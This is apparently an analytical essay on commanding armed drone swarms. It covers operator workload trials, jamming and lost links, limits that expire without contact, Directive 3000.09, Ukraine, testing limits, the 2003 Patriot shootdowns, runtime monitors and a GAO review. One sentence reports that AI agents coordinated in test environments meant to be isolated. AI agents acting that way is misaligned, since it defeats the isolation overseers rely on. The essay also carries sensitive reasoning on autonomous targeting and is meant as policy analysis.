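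Both commanders were developers of the system and practised with it every week. During twelve shifts, sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks used the readings to estimate several kinds of workload and produced a combined score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue.

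The results look reassuring. About 3 percent of the usable workload estimates (377 of 12,181) showed overload, and none showed underload. The average estimate was about 47. The commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the estimates.

The highest score, 70, came on 16 November, when official visitors were watching and the team wanted as many robots in the air as possible. The commander that day sent out 103 different vehicles over a two-hour shift, though not necessarily all at once. At least 12 of them existed only in simulation, because the team had 91 physical robots available. Of the day's 127 overload estimates, 70 came in the 35 minutes before the visitors left. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that stress probably inflated the physical part of the estimate, which relies on heart rate and breathing, so some of this apparent overload may have been nervousness about being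 watched.

The longest stretch of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. It came the following day, after the radio network had failed, while the commander was struggling to send orders to a small group of simulated vehicles. The number of robots had little to do with it. In interviews, one commander described feeling "red lined" when he couldn't trust the dispatcher to choose robots and had to pick them by hand. On one shift the program was assigning real and simulated vehicles interchangeably while people stood near the real ones, so a wrong pick could have injured someone. He said they were "flying blind" on another occasion, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

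Those moments fit Lewis's classes. While the dispatcher worked, the commander could move dozens of robots with one order, and more robots added little work. When the dispatcher failed, the commander had to direct the robots one by one. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier theories, including her own early thesis work, had suggested that one person could handle only a limited number. Much of that research involved ground robots, which have to get past kerbs and other obstacles that aircraft can often fly over. The OFFSET results suggest that the number of robots matters less than how often the automation requires the operator to deal with them individually.

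The workload figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. An eye tracker wouldn't fit under the headset, so Adams and colleagues filled in visual workload with an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, even though visual attention is probably the largest part of this job. The noise meter broke down on every shift, and they replaced the bad readings with random values drawn around the average of the good ones. They also didn't compare the results with those of a smaller swarm or a larger command team, or publish a score for how well the commanders carried out their missions. Completing a mission under tolerable strain is an achievement, but it doesn't show how many good decisions the commander missed.

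The claim that one person controlled the swarm also needs some qualification, because others changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the dispatcher and gave the commander instructions by radio. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes another OFFSET team that used five human roles, including a swarm operator and a swarm health engineer. Its "swarm commander" set the objectives and adjusted the plan but did not directly command the swarm. On the last day at Fort Campbell, the two commanders in Adams's study split their part of the town between them, east and west. One found the work easier, but the other found it harder because he had to tell his colleague what he was doing and work out which of them had caused things to happen near the boundary. There was still a single authority, since the team leader could settle a disagreement, but a swarm of a hundred drones needs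 more than one person to run it.

### Swarms that change size, and orders in plain language

A swarm in combat loses members and gains reinforcements, so its operator rarely gets used to one size. Hunt and colleagues tested how this affects people in two online experiments with 34 participants in total. Each participant watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones flying across a map. During each clip one drone vanished, and afterwards the participant named its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7.

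Adding or removing two to four drones did not consistently affect accuracy, but it changed how hard the task felt. After a small increase, participants generally rated the task as no harder, and sometimes easier, than when they had already been watching that many drones. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it as harder by the same comparison, as if some of the earlier strain remained. Once the change reached eight drones, this effect on workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues think a big enough change makes people start afresh, and suggest that designers could add drones gradually and use large changes to clear leftover strain.

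I wouldn't redesign a command post around this yet. The participants gave no orders, their mistakes had no bad consequences, and software can detect a missing drone more reliably than any person. Hunt and colleagues say much the same, and expect operators to spend most of their time assigning tasks and handling unfamiliar problems. A display should probably alert the operator clearly to losses instead of leaving the operator to notice them.

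Spoken or written orders could make assigning tasks faster. An officer can say "watch the north side of the school with anything that has a camera" in a few seconds, and an orchestrator can work out which drones to send. This would move work from Lewis's middle class into the constant one. But speech takes attention too. Both OFFSET commanders said talking to colleagues added to their workload, especially when someone switched quickly between asking for information and giving new tasks.

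The software also has to interpret orders given in plain language. If the major orders the drones to follow "the launcher by the bridge" and the area has two bridges, the software has to choose one or ask her. It could show her the boundary, the target and the deadline on a map and wait for her to confirm them, though this would use up some of the time she saved. A useful trial of spoken orders would measure how busy the officer felt, and also count how often the software misunderstood her and how often she caught the mistake.

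### Steering the aim and judging the attack

At Fort Campbell, printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and explosives. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up what it represented and triggered the response, so the robots never had to identify real objects by their appearance. Adams and colleagues note that a system with real image recognition would make more mistakes and might increase the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises, but found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was short and the robots often lost contact. The study is therefore evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots around a town whose contents are already labelled, but not that one person can check what the robots have found.

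The more possible targets a system reports, the more one person has to check. The officer in The Cove's example had ninety seconds to authorise one strike. If ninety seconds is long enough to judge a target, which is uncertain, one person could judge forty an hour without a break. Ten drones that each report a possible launcher every ten minutes would produce sixty reports an hour, and a hundred drones would produce six hundred. Better coordination among the drones would remove some duplicates, but it might also help them find more targets.

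An army can keep the number of judgments manageable by making them before launch. If the major has examined one launcher and approved an attack on it, she makes one judgment however many drones take part, and the auction settles the rest. She could instead add people. Scharre suggests dividing the work by function, so that one person monitors the vehicles, another sets goals and a third approves the use of force. At ninety seconds a target, approving six hundred targets an hour would take fifteen people doing nothing else. They could all work under the major's authority, since she could overrule any of them, but she would have seen hardly any of the targets herself.

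The third possibility is to approve a class of target and leave the individual judgments to the machines, as the major did with "launchers in this area". That keeps her workload low and lets her steer the swarm. At any moment before the strike, she could have moved every drone to another valley with a single order, but nothing would have prompted her to look at the lorry.

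## What happens when the link to the commander is cut?

Once an enemy cuts the link, the machines can do only what their designers and commander arranged beforehand. They can stop, keep following their last order, or make new decisions themselves. The major could have moved all her drones to another valley with a single order, but only if it had reached them. An enemy who knows this will try to jam the radio first.

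### Why jamming favours local decisions

A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out the wanted signal at the receiver. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a message from a drone 200 metres away arrives 10,000 times stronger than one from an equally powerful transmitter at a headquarters 20 kilometres away. Real headquarters can use bigger transmitters and directional aerials, but a jammer that blocks their signal may still leave neighbouring drones able to communicate, and those drones can carry on if they divide the work among themselves.

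Losing the link is the strongest military argument for distributed decisions. For most other benefits, such as faster reactions or fewer operators, a commander has to give up some control. When the enemy jams her link, she has already lost that control, and the only choice left is what the machines do without her.

The US Air Force faced the same problem with its own headquarters. Its theatre commanders ran air campaigns from air operations centres at fixed ground sites. Kikuchi cites David Deptula's description of such a centre as an "extremely lucrative target" for long-range missiles. He also cites General Michael Hostage, then head of Air Combat Command, who argued in 2014 that centralised control had seemed adequate in Iraq and Afghanistan because nobody there had interfered with American networks.

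Jamming is a better argument for letting each drone act alone than for letting them decide together, because a closer or more powerful jammer can cut the links between drones too. In *Designing for Doctrine*, an essay published by the US Air Force's Air University, Enloe argues that a swarm whose members need constant messages, whether from headquarters or from each other, is really "one solitary system". He would give each drone its own means of navigation and three rules borrowed from a computer model of flocking birds: avoid collisions, match the neighbours' velocity and stay close to them. Such a swarm can lose members and keep flying. Enloe accepts that it would be less precise, and he reports no trials. His rules cover only how to fly, so they don't help a drone decide whether to attack.

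### Stop, continue or decide afresh

A drone can't directly detect that its link to the commander has been cut. If it receives nothing, the cause might be jamming, a broken aerial or a commander who has sent no orders. Headquarters therefore commonly sends a short "heartbeat" signal at regular intervals, and the drone treats several missed heartbeats as a lost link.

If the drones stop attacking when they lose the link, they circle, land or fly home. Nobody gets hit by mistake, but the enemy can end any attack with only a jammer, and troops who were relying on the drones lose them without warning. Stopping can also be difficult, because a drone that breaks off close to its target is still carrying live explosives and has to land or crash somewhere.

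If the drones continue, they attack the launcher the major selected and nothing else. The enemy then gains much less from jamming, but the drones may carry out an order she has since cancelled. Frederick Coleman, whom Kikuchi cites, recommends something similar for air operations. He thinks a complete loss of communications is unlikely if a force spreads its planning over many sites, so units that lose contact should follow the latest version of the plan and update it when the link returns. But a pilot, unlike these drones, can abandon a plan that has stopped making sense.

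If the drones decide afresh, they look for other launchers and choose which to attack. The enemy then gains little by jamming, but the drones may strike something that no person selected, such as the farmer's lorry.

A designer can also choose a different option for each function. The scouts could keep searching while the armed drones hold their fire. The major would get a useful map when the link came back, but the launchers marked on it might already have fired.

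### An analogy from databases

In 2002 the computer scientists Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that if a network can split, the system running on it can't guarantee both consistency and availability. Consistency means that anyone who reads a value gets the latest one. Availability means that every request to a working machine gets a response.

Their argument needs only two machines, each with a copy of the same value, and a network that loses every message between them. Someone changes the value on one machine, which accepts the change because it has to be available. Someone else then asks the other machine for the value. That machine never received the change, so it can either return the old value, which breaks consistency, or not answer, which breaks availability.

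Suppose the value is the major's order. During the jamming she changes it from "strike" to "hold fire", but the copy on the drone above the launcher still reads "strike". If the drone attacks, it disobeys her current order. If it waits for confirmation, it can't disobey her, but it can't strike either, even if she never changed her mind. Better software can't remove this choice, and the same limit is why the split auction could send two drones to one target.

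The analogy breaks down in several ways:

- A database that doesn't answer usually leaves the world as it was, but a drone that waits uses fuel and may lose sight of the launcher.
- Consistency requires only that the copies match. Ten drones can agree perfectly that a lorry is a launcher.
- A machine that has lost contact can't learn of a change to a database, but a drone has a camera. If the picture shows children around the launcher, that is some evidence that the major would now cancel the strike.
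- The theorem is about guarantees. A commander may accept a small risk that her order has changed, particularly over a few minutes.

### How authority goes stale

Suppose the major approves a strike on a launcher at a known position, and the jamming starts just afterwards. If the launcher drives off at 40 km/h, it travels about 13 km in 20 minutes. If it can go in any direction, the area it might be in is

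$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

where $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time since anyone last saw it. After five minutes this is about 35 square kilometres, and after 20 minutes it is about 560. Roads and hills reduce the area a good deal, but doubling the time still roughly quadruples it in open country. The wider the drones have to search, the more likely they are to find a different launcher, or something that resembles one.

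If one drone has kept its camera on the launcher, the others have its location. But the permission to strike may be out of date, because tracking the launcher doesn't show whether the major still wants to hit it. A ceasefire may have begun, or her own infantry may have reached the road. People walking at 5 km/h cover about 1.7 km in 20 minutes, so a street that was empty when she approved the strike may be full when the drones arrive.

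### Limits that work without a link

The major can't correct the drones during the jamming, but she can put limits in the order beforehand.

| Limit | Example | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Strike only in this valley | Following a launcher into a town | The launcher escapes by crossing the boundary |
| Time | No strikes after 06:00 | Hitting infantry who are due there at 06:30 | A launcher that appears at 06:01 is safe |
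| Target type | Strike only launchers | Attacking other kinds of vehicle on purpose | The limit is only as good as the recognition software |
| Expiry | Permission lapses five minutes after the last contact | Acting for long on an order that she may have cancelled | The enemy can stop the attack by jamming for more than five minutes |

An area limit requires the drones to know where they are, which is difficult if the enemy also jams satellite navigation. Enloe points out that a drone can navigate with inertial sensors, a map and an altimeter, within some margin of error. If that margin is 500 metres, the designer has to keep the drones 500 metres inside the real boundary. In a valley two kilometres wide, this halves the width they can use.

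Expiry differs from an ordinary time limit because each new contact restarts the count. The right period depends on how far the major will let the target move. If she accepts three kilometres, permission to strike a vehicle moving at 40 km/h has to lapse after four and a half minutes. But if the drones need ten minutes to reach the valley and jamming starts at launch, the permission lapses before they arrive. She can allow more time and accept greater risk, launch from closer, or have a scout keep the vehicle in view.

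Because the permission expires, she also knows that no drone still has it if she stops renewing it during the jamming and waits five minutes. This assumes that the drones' clocks are accurate and the software works. She can then send infantry into the valley without having heard from a single drone. Gilbert and Lynch's theorem still holds, because the drones are no longer available.

Sending renewals by radio is also risky, because the transmissions can reveal a unit's position. Kikuchi notes that under the US Navy's 2020 doctrine, forces may deliberately limit their use of networks to avoid detection. If the drones' permission to attack expires soon after each renewal, a commander who stops transmitting to hide also lets that permission lapse.

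### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected.

The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* no longer contains that rule. Its removal has less practical effect than it might seem, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails counts as autonomous and needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The 2012 edition also required senior review for such a drone.

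Under the directive, a weapon that can't keep to the intended time and area must end the engagement or ask an operator. This rule still applies when the link is cut, but no operator can answer, so the weapon has to end the engagement. If it can stay within its limits, the directive doesn't require it to stop merely because it has lost contact. This fits Horowitz's (2025) argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, although officials often claim it does.

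Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new edition still counts jamming as a possible cause of failure. By definition, an operator-supervised weapon must let its operator step in, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". An interceptor that keeps firing after jamming cuts off its supervisor arguably doesn't fit that definition, and so can't use the exemption from senior review that covers base defence. Its designers could run a cable to the supervisor. They could also make the interceptor stop when the link fails, but then an attacker could jam the link and hit the base.

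### Jamming and onboard autonomy in Ukraine

The best evidence of what armies do under heavy jamming comes from Ukraine. According to Bondar and Mande's paper for CSIS, most drones there still depend on a continuous link to an operator. If jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, most of them crash or drift off course. A typical strike needs a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander to decide whether to attack.

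Bondar and Mande describe automatic target recognition and navigation aids as already routine in Ukraine. These can help most at the end of a flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Commonly, the operator selects a vehicle on the screen and the software steers the drone into it even if the link fails. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 40 km/h travels 200 metres. The drone is therefore following a last order that is only seconds old. The American directive would treat this as semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the target.

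It is less clear whether anyone has gone further. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, although Russia's V2U has come closest. But later in the same paper, when urging the United States to start experimenting, they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Perhaps they mean that Russia is trying out unfinished systems in combat. The first statement is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

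They also give no hit rates or error rates for the recognition software. Soldiers' routine use of it is better evidence than a manufacturer's demonstration, because units under fire tend to stop using equipment that doesn't help. But routine use doesn't show how often the software picks out the wrong vehicle, or how well it would work if no operator had chosen the target first.

Jamming doesn't always force an army to delegate. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the operator keeps control until impact.

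### Can mission command work for machines?

The fear of losing contact has led to more delegation among officers. The US Navy formally adopted mission command in April 2020 and the Air Force followed a year later. Kikuchi attributes this mainly to the expectation that China or Russia would disrupt American communications in a war. The Air Force also changed its slogan to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". Under "distributed control", the theatre commander can hand planning and coordination to lower headquarters, which can keep operations going if they lose contact with the main centre.

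Some naval writers think this goes too far. A warship's defences can probably stop the missiles from a single attacker, so several ships have to fire together, often at targets that only distant sensors can detect. Kikuchi cites Dmitry Filipoff, who would leave the decision to fire anti-ship missiles with a higher commander because mission command could undermine massed fire. Tom Clarity proposes a method that closely resembles a swarm. Scattered ships get target data from a brief spell of contact or their own sensors, then the ship nearest the target sets the direction and timing of the attack and the others join in. Clarity thinks this would take remarkable trust between crews.

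Drones could copy Clarity's method quite easily, since "follow the nearest" is a simple rule. Other parts of mission command are harder to transfer. Daniel Stefanus, whom Kikuchi also cites, argues that before communications are cut, subordinates need to know in detail how their commander thinks and what she would permit. An engineer can program the permissions more easily than the thinking. The lieutenant holding the bridge knows that the brigade needs to cross it at dawn, so if he sees the brigade turn back, he can work out that the bridge no longer matters.

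*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* criticises NATO's definition of mission command for seeming to delegate only execution, which even Russia's rigid system does. By this standard, a drone that loses contact and continues on its last order isn't under mission command. The article also calls for abort criteria and a clear division between human and machine authority. One way to apply both ideas is to let drones that have lost contact do less than the order permits, but never more. A drone could call off a strike because there were children beside the launcher, but it couldn't add a second launcher to its target list. An enemy who learned the abort criteria could exploit them by parking launchers next to schools.

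Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, worry less about losing the link than about links that let superiors control units in too much detail. In 1940 the German 7th Panzer Division made its own decisions as it advanced through France, and its superiors didn't have the technology to control it in detail. In 2003 the entire chain of command could watch the US 1st Marine Division advance into Iraq, and the division kept its freedom only because higher headquarters chose not to interfere. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve targets even for operations by a squad or platoon. Kikuchi describes a naval case in which staff at higher headquarters used chat messages to give ships "rudder and engine orders".

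In June 2026, the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents to give commanders faster access to better information, NDTV reported. If commanders get used to making every decision through such a network, engineers will have little reason to build drones that can work without it, and officers will get little practice working without it. Enloe thinks self-reliant drones are unlikely unless the armed forces explicitly require them, partly because designers and senior officers both want precise, predictable execution.

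## Can a system of many interacting parts be tested well enough to trust?

Tests can show that a group of machines works in conditions like those tested. They can't cover every way the machines might interact, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in as many trials as an army can run. So officers who want predictable execution also need limits that hold when the group does something the testers never saw, and records they can use to explain it afterwards.

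### Why testing each drone isn't enough

Suppose each of the ten drones has six modes, such as searching, relaying messages and attacking. An engineer can check every drone in every mode with 60 tests. But the group can be in $6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ combinations of modes, and testing each combination in flight for one minute would take 115 years.

That number overstates the difficulty a little. If the drones are interchangeable, only the number in each mode matters, and there are 3,003 possibilities. Often it does matter which drone does what, since a relay is useful only if it is between two others. Even then, a simulator that ran a thousand combinations a second would get through all 60 million in 17 hours. But the order of events can matter too. There are about 3.7 quadrillion ways to go from one combination to another, and the same simulator would need more than 100,000 years to test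 them.

Testers can shorten the list by assuming that most failures involve only two drones. The ten drones form 45 pairs, each with 36 combinations of modes, so there are 1,620 combinations to cover. Each flight of the whole group covers 45 of them. These flights should catch a returning drone that tends to fly into an attacking one. They could easily miss the split auction, in which A and B both went for target X because a ridge had blocked their messages. Directive 3000.09 requires analysis of emergent behaviour, but analysts working from a list of modes would have no reason to test the effect of a ridge.

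### Thirty thousand trials

Testers can instead fly realistic missions and count the failures. If a mission fails with probability $p$ and the missions are independent, the chance of $n$ missions in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the testers need a run of successes so long that a system with exactly that failure rate would manage it at most 5 percent of the time:

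$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

At ten missions a day, this takes about eight years. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 missions. Strictly speaking, testing must start again after any software update that could affect the result.

Missions are independent if a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. Swarm trials rarely meet this condition. Ten drones on one mission share software and weather and influence each other through their messages, so the mission counts as one trial, not ten. Simulated missions are easy to run in large numbers, but an error in the simulator affects every one of them. Even separating the systems may not be enough to make trials independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt,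 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found in August 2026 that civilian AI agents had coordinated in test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

The trials also have to resemble wartime conditions. If the recognition software fails over snow, 30,000 flights over a desert will not reveal that failure, and an enemy will look for the conditions that the testers left out.

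### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed all three people aboard. The Army had used Patriot since the early 1980s, and each battery had a human crew within a formal chain of command, so it wasn't a swarm. But the official investigations describe a failure in how the parts interacted, even though most of the people and equipment did what they were supposed to do.

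On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards a nearby air base. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's display showed the crew an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

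The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and several of them had to coincide. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, so a descending aircraft could match them. The Tornado's transponder didn't answer the query because of a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that might have helped. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of what else was flying.

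Yet almost everyone involved had passed their own check. The ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the Tornado kept to the published speed and height. The Patriot crew followed the rules for self-defence, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command reached the same conclusion.

The other shootdown happened even though the units were sharing reports. On 2 April, near Karbala, a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators at all three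 sites "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

If two batteries each mislabel one aircraft in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will mislabel the same aircraft about once in a million. If they run the same software and watch the same flight path, the second report adds much less evidence. Central Command's summary didn't explain why the operators mistook a jet for a missile, so it's hard to say to what extent the errors had a common cause. But the matching reports clearly persuaded people more than they should have. Drones that vote on whether a lorry is a launcher could fail in the same way.

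The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, identified three main shortfalls. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries, warships and radar aircraft didn't share one picture of the sky. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for every enemy missile the batteries engaged. The board recommended sharing data better and giving operators more control.

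This record looks better or worse depending on what one counts. Two aircraft in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, so a system that met the 1-in-10,000 standard could easily have shot down as many. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts engagements instead. Two of the eleven targets that American Patriot units engaged were friendly, or 18 percent. A contractor could truthfully report either figure, so a test plan has to specify beforehand whether a "trial" is a flight, an hour of operation or a decision to fire.

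Hawley, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, also found that operational tests had already revealed that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it detected. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and the finding never reached training or tactics. Even a perfect test programme would have done little to help crews who weren't told the results. Crews practised routines instead of judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because the causes went back to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

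This evidence doesn't clearly support either more or less centralisation. A better link to headquarters might well have saved the Tornado, but in the F/A-18 case the command centre gave the order to fire. In both cases a single combined headquarters in Qatar had overall command of the war, in line with standard allied doctrine. A single authority at the top is useful for settling disagreements, but the published accounts don't mention any.

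Air defenders still shoot down their own side's aircraft. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 as jets were returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, while Houthi forces were attacking the ships, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation for accidents like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately see, and tightly coupled if one step quickly follows another, with little time for anyone to stop and think.

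Complex systems need local discretion, because whoever is nearest the trouble has to work out what is happening, often by trying things the manual doesn't cover. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time to improvise and one person's improvisation can upset everyone else's work. In a system with both properties, the same people would have to improvise and follow strict orders at the same time. Perrow thought that nobody could organise such a system well and that it would have occasional serious accidents however hard its staff tried. He wanted society to abandon some of these systems, including nuclear power.

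An armed swarm probably has both properties. The split auction could send two drones to one target for a reason that neither could detect, and there is no time to consult anyone in the last seconds of an attack. Designers can ease the dilemma by loosening the coupling. If a drone has to circle for two minutes between choosing a target and attacking it, people have a chance to notice a mistake, but the launcher could drive away in that time.

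The best-known reply to Perrow came from research on "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology with surprisingly few accidents. In 1987, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where the work is complex and tightly coupled. The crews had a strict formal hierarchy, but when the pace picked up, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, and even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flying. They could combine the two styles because they trained constantly and checked each other's work. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that a shared culture can partly replace central control, since people who share assumptions tend to make compatible decisions on their own. Mission command depends on much the same idea.

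The good safety record of aircraft carriers doesn't prove Perrow wrong, because a good record may be partly luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined the American nuclear forces, whose record seemed to support the optimists, and found a long series of near-accidents.

The carrier research also applies more to the people around a swarm than to the swarm itself. A deck crew handles thousands of landings and discusses the ones that went wrong, whereas a drone detects an anomaly only if an engineer has defined what counts as one. The Patriot crews also had a formal hierarchy, but by Hawley's account they had far less practice in questioning what they saw. An army can give crews that practice without changing the software.

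### Runtime monitors

Since tests can't cover everything, engineers can limit the harm that untested behaviour does. One way is to add a runtime monitor, a simple, separately checked program that watches a complex one and overrides it when it leaves set limits. On a drone it might work as follows:

1. The complex software proposes an action, such as a turn to the north.
2. The monitor predicts where the drone would be a few seconds later.
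3. If the drone would still be inside its limits, the monitor lets the action go ahead.
4. If not, the monitor hands control to a basic backup program, which turns the drone away from the boundary or flies it home.

Engineers need to check the monitor and the backup, which are much smaller than the complex software, but they don't need to understand everything that software might do. They also need to make sure that the backup always has enough time to work. For example, a drone that flies at 30 metres a second and needs four seconds to turn has to start turning 120 metres before the boundary, plus a margin for navigation error.

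A monitor can enforce only limits that it can measure. It can check whether the drone is still in the valley and whether the deadline has passed. But if the monitor and the drones all rely on the scout that labelled the lorry a "launcher", the monitor will allow the strike. A monitor that checked whether the Patriot crew's target met the criteria and had failed to answer the query would have allowed them to shoot down the Tornado. The backups can also interact. If all ten drones turn for home at once and at the same height, they may collide.

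### Limits on the whole group

A limit on the group's total needs something that the machines share. To enforce her limit of three strikes, the major could issue three electronic tokens, each good for one strike. A drone may pass a token to another drone, but it can't fire without using one up. This limit holds even when jamming splits the group, because neither half can create a token. If she also ties each token to a different target, two drones can't both fire at X. But if a drone crashes while holding a token, the group loses that strike. And unless she ties the tokens to particular targets, they limit only the number of strikes, so the drones could use all three on lorries.

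A more general weakness is that people can set limits only on kinds of behaviour they have imagined.

### Proofs for small protocols

The token rule is simple enough for a formal proof, which covers every possible sequence of events instead of only those that the testers tried. The proof uses the sum of the tokens that drones hold, the tokens in transit by radio and the strikes already made, which starts at three. A drone deletes its own copy of a token when it sends it, so sending and receiving leave the total unchanged. Firing turns a held token into a strike, which also leaves the total unchanged. A lost message or a crash removes a token and lowers the total. No step raises the total, so the group can never make a fourth strike, however many drones it has.

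The proof assumes that each message arrives at most once. Radios often repeat a message if they receive no acknowledgement, and a drone that received both copies might count two tokens. Designers can fix this by numbering every transfer and having the drones ignore repeats. But if a sender receives no acknowledgement and takes the token back, two drones may hold it, so the designers have to forbid senders from reclaiming tokens and accept that some will be lost. Much of the value of a proof comes from finding gaps like these before enemy action or bad weather exposes them.

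For more complicated rules, a computer can check every state that a model of the system can reach, a method called model checking. It can check 60 million combinations of modes, but if each drone can also be in any of 100 places, the number of states rises to about $6 \times 10^{27}$, which is far too many to list. Engineers therefore tend to prove things about small protocols, such as passing tokens or confirming a stop command, and about simplified models of everything else.

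A proof doesn't cover whatever the model leaves out. The auction's guarantee applied to the bids but not to their accuracy. The proof about tokens doesn't show whether the camera can tell a launcher from a lorry, and it fails if an enemy captures a drone and copies its tokens.

### Tracing a decision afterwards

The Defense Science Board noted that the Patriot investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes, and they were dealing with only a few crews and aircraft.

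An investigator would trace the strike on the lorry by working backwards. The armed drone's log should show which program sent it the task. The allocation program's log should show which label led to that task and which of the major's orders permitted it. The scout's log should contain the picture, the label, the confidence score and the version of the recognition software.

The drones' clocks also have to agree. Suppose the scout withdrew its label at 10:00:02 and the armed drone fired at 10:00:03. If their clocks could differ by two seconds, an investigator can't tell which happened first. Even with perfect clocks, the withdrawal might not have reached the armed drone before it fired. It therefore helps to number every message and have each drone record which ones it received before firing, so that the investigator can see what information it had.

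An armed drone may destroy its log along with its target, and a jammer may stop it from sending a copy first. Even a complete log can show that the software gave the lorry a score of 0.94 but not show why. The log is useful only if someone reads it before the next mission.

### The GAO's review of ten Pentagon projects

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department had 378 recorded uses of AI in February 2026. The auditors examined a selection that included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, they surveyed ten parts of the department about ten projects, and most had taken at least initial steps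 to set up oversight and apply the department's six responsible-AI tenets.

KJZZ reported that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations. A team that looks for risks will usually find some, so this may not be bad news. It is more worrying that three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. When a system's parts interact, some faults may appear only once many copies are in use, and those three projects might have nobody watching for them.

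The GAO chose the ten projects, and some were at an early stage, so the proportions don't necessarily apply to the other 368. The survey also relied on officials' reports about their own work. It is better evidence of how the Pentagon manages AI than of how reliable any particular system is.

The office meant to help these teams is understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. A working council where parts of the department compare problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of those parts told the GAO they had difficulties in that period that more collaboration could have eased. The Army's experience with Patriot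 suggests why this matters, because there too knowledge of a fault didn't reach the people who needed it.

The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the office's reorganisation.

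## Which designs have armed forces chosen?

Most designs that armed forces have made public have three levels. A person sets the aim, a layer of software turns it into tasks, and the machines work out the details. The demand for a single authority explains the person at the top fairly well, but it explains the software less well, because armies also want the software so that they need fewer operators and can connect drones from rival manufacturers. Ukraine's Delta, which has probably been used in more drone combat than any of the others, barely fits the pattern.

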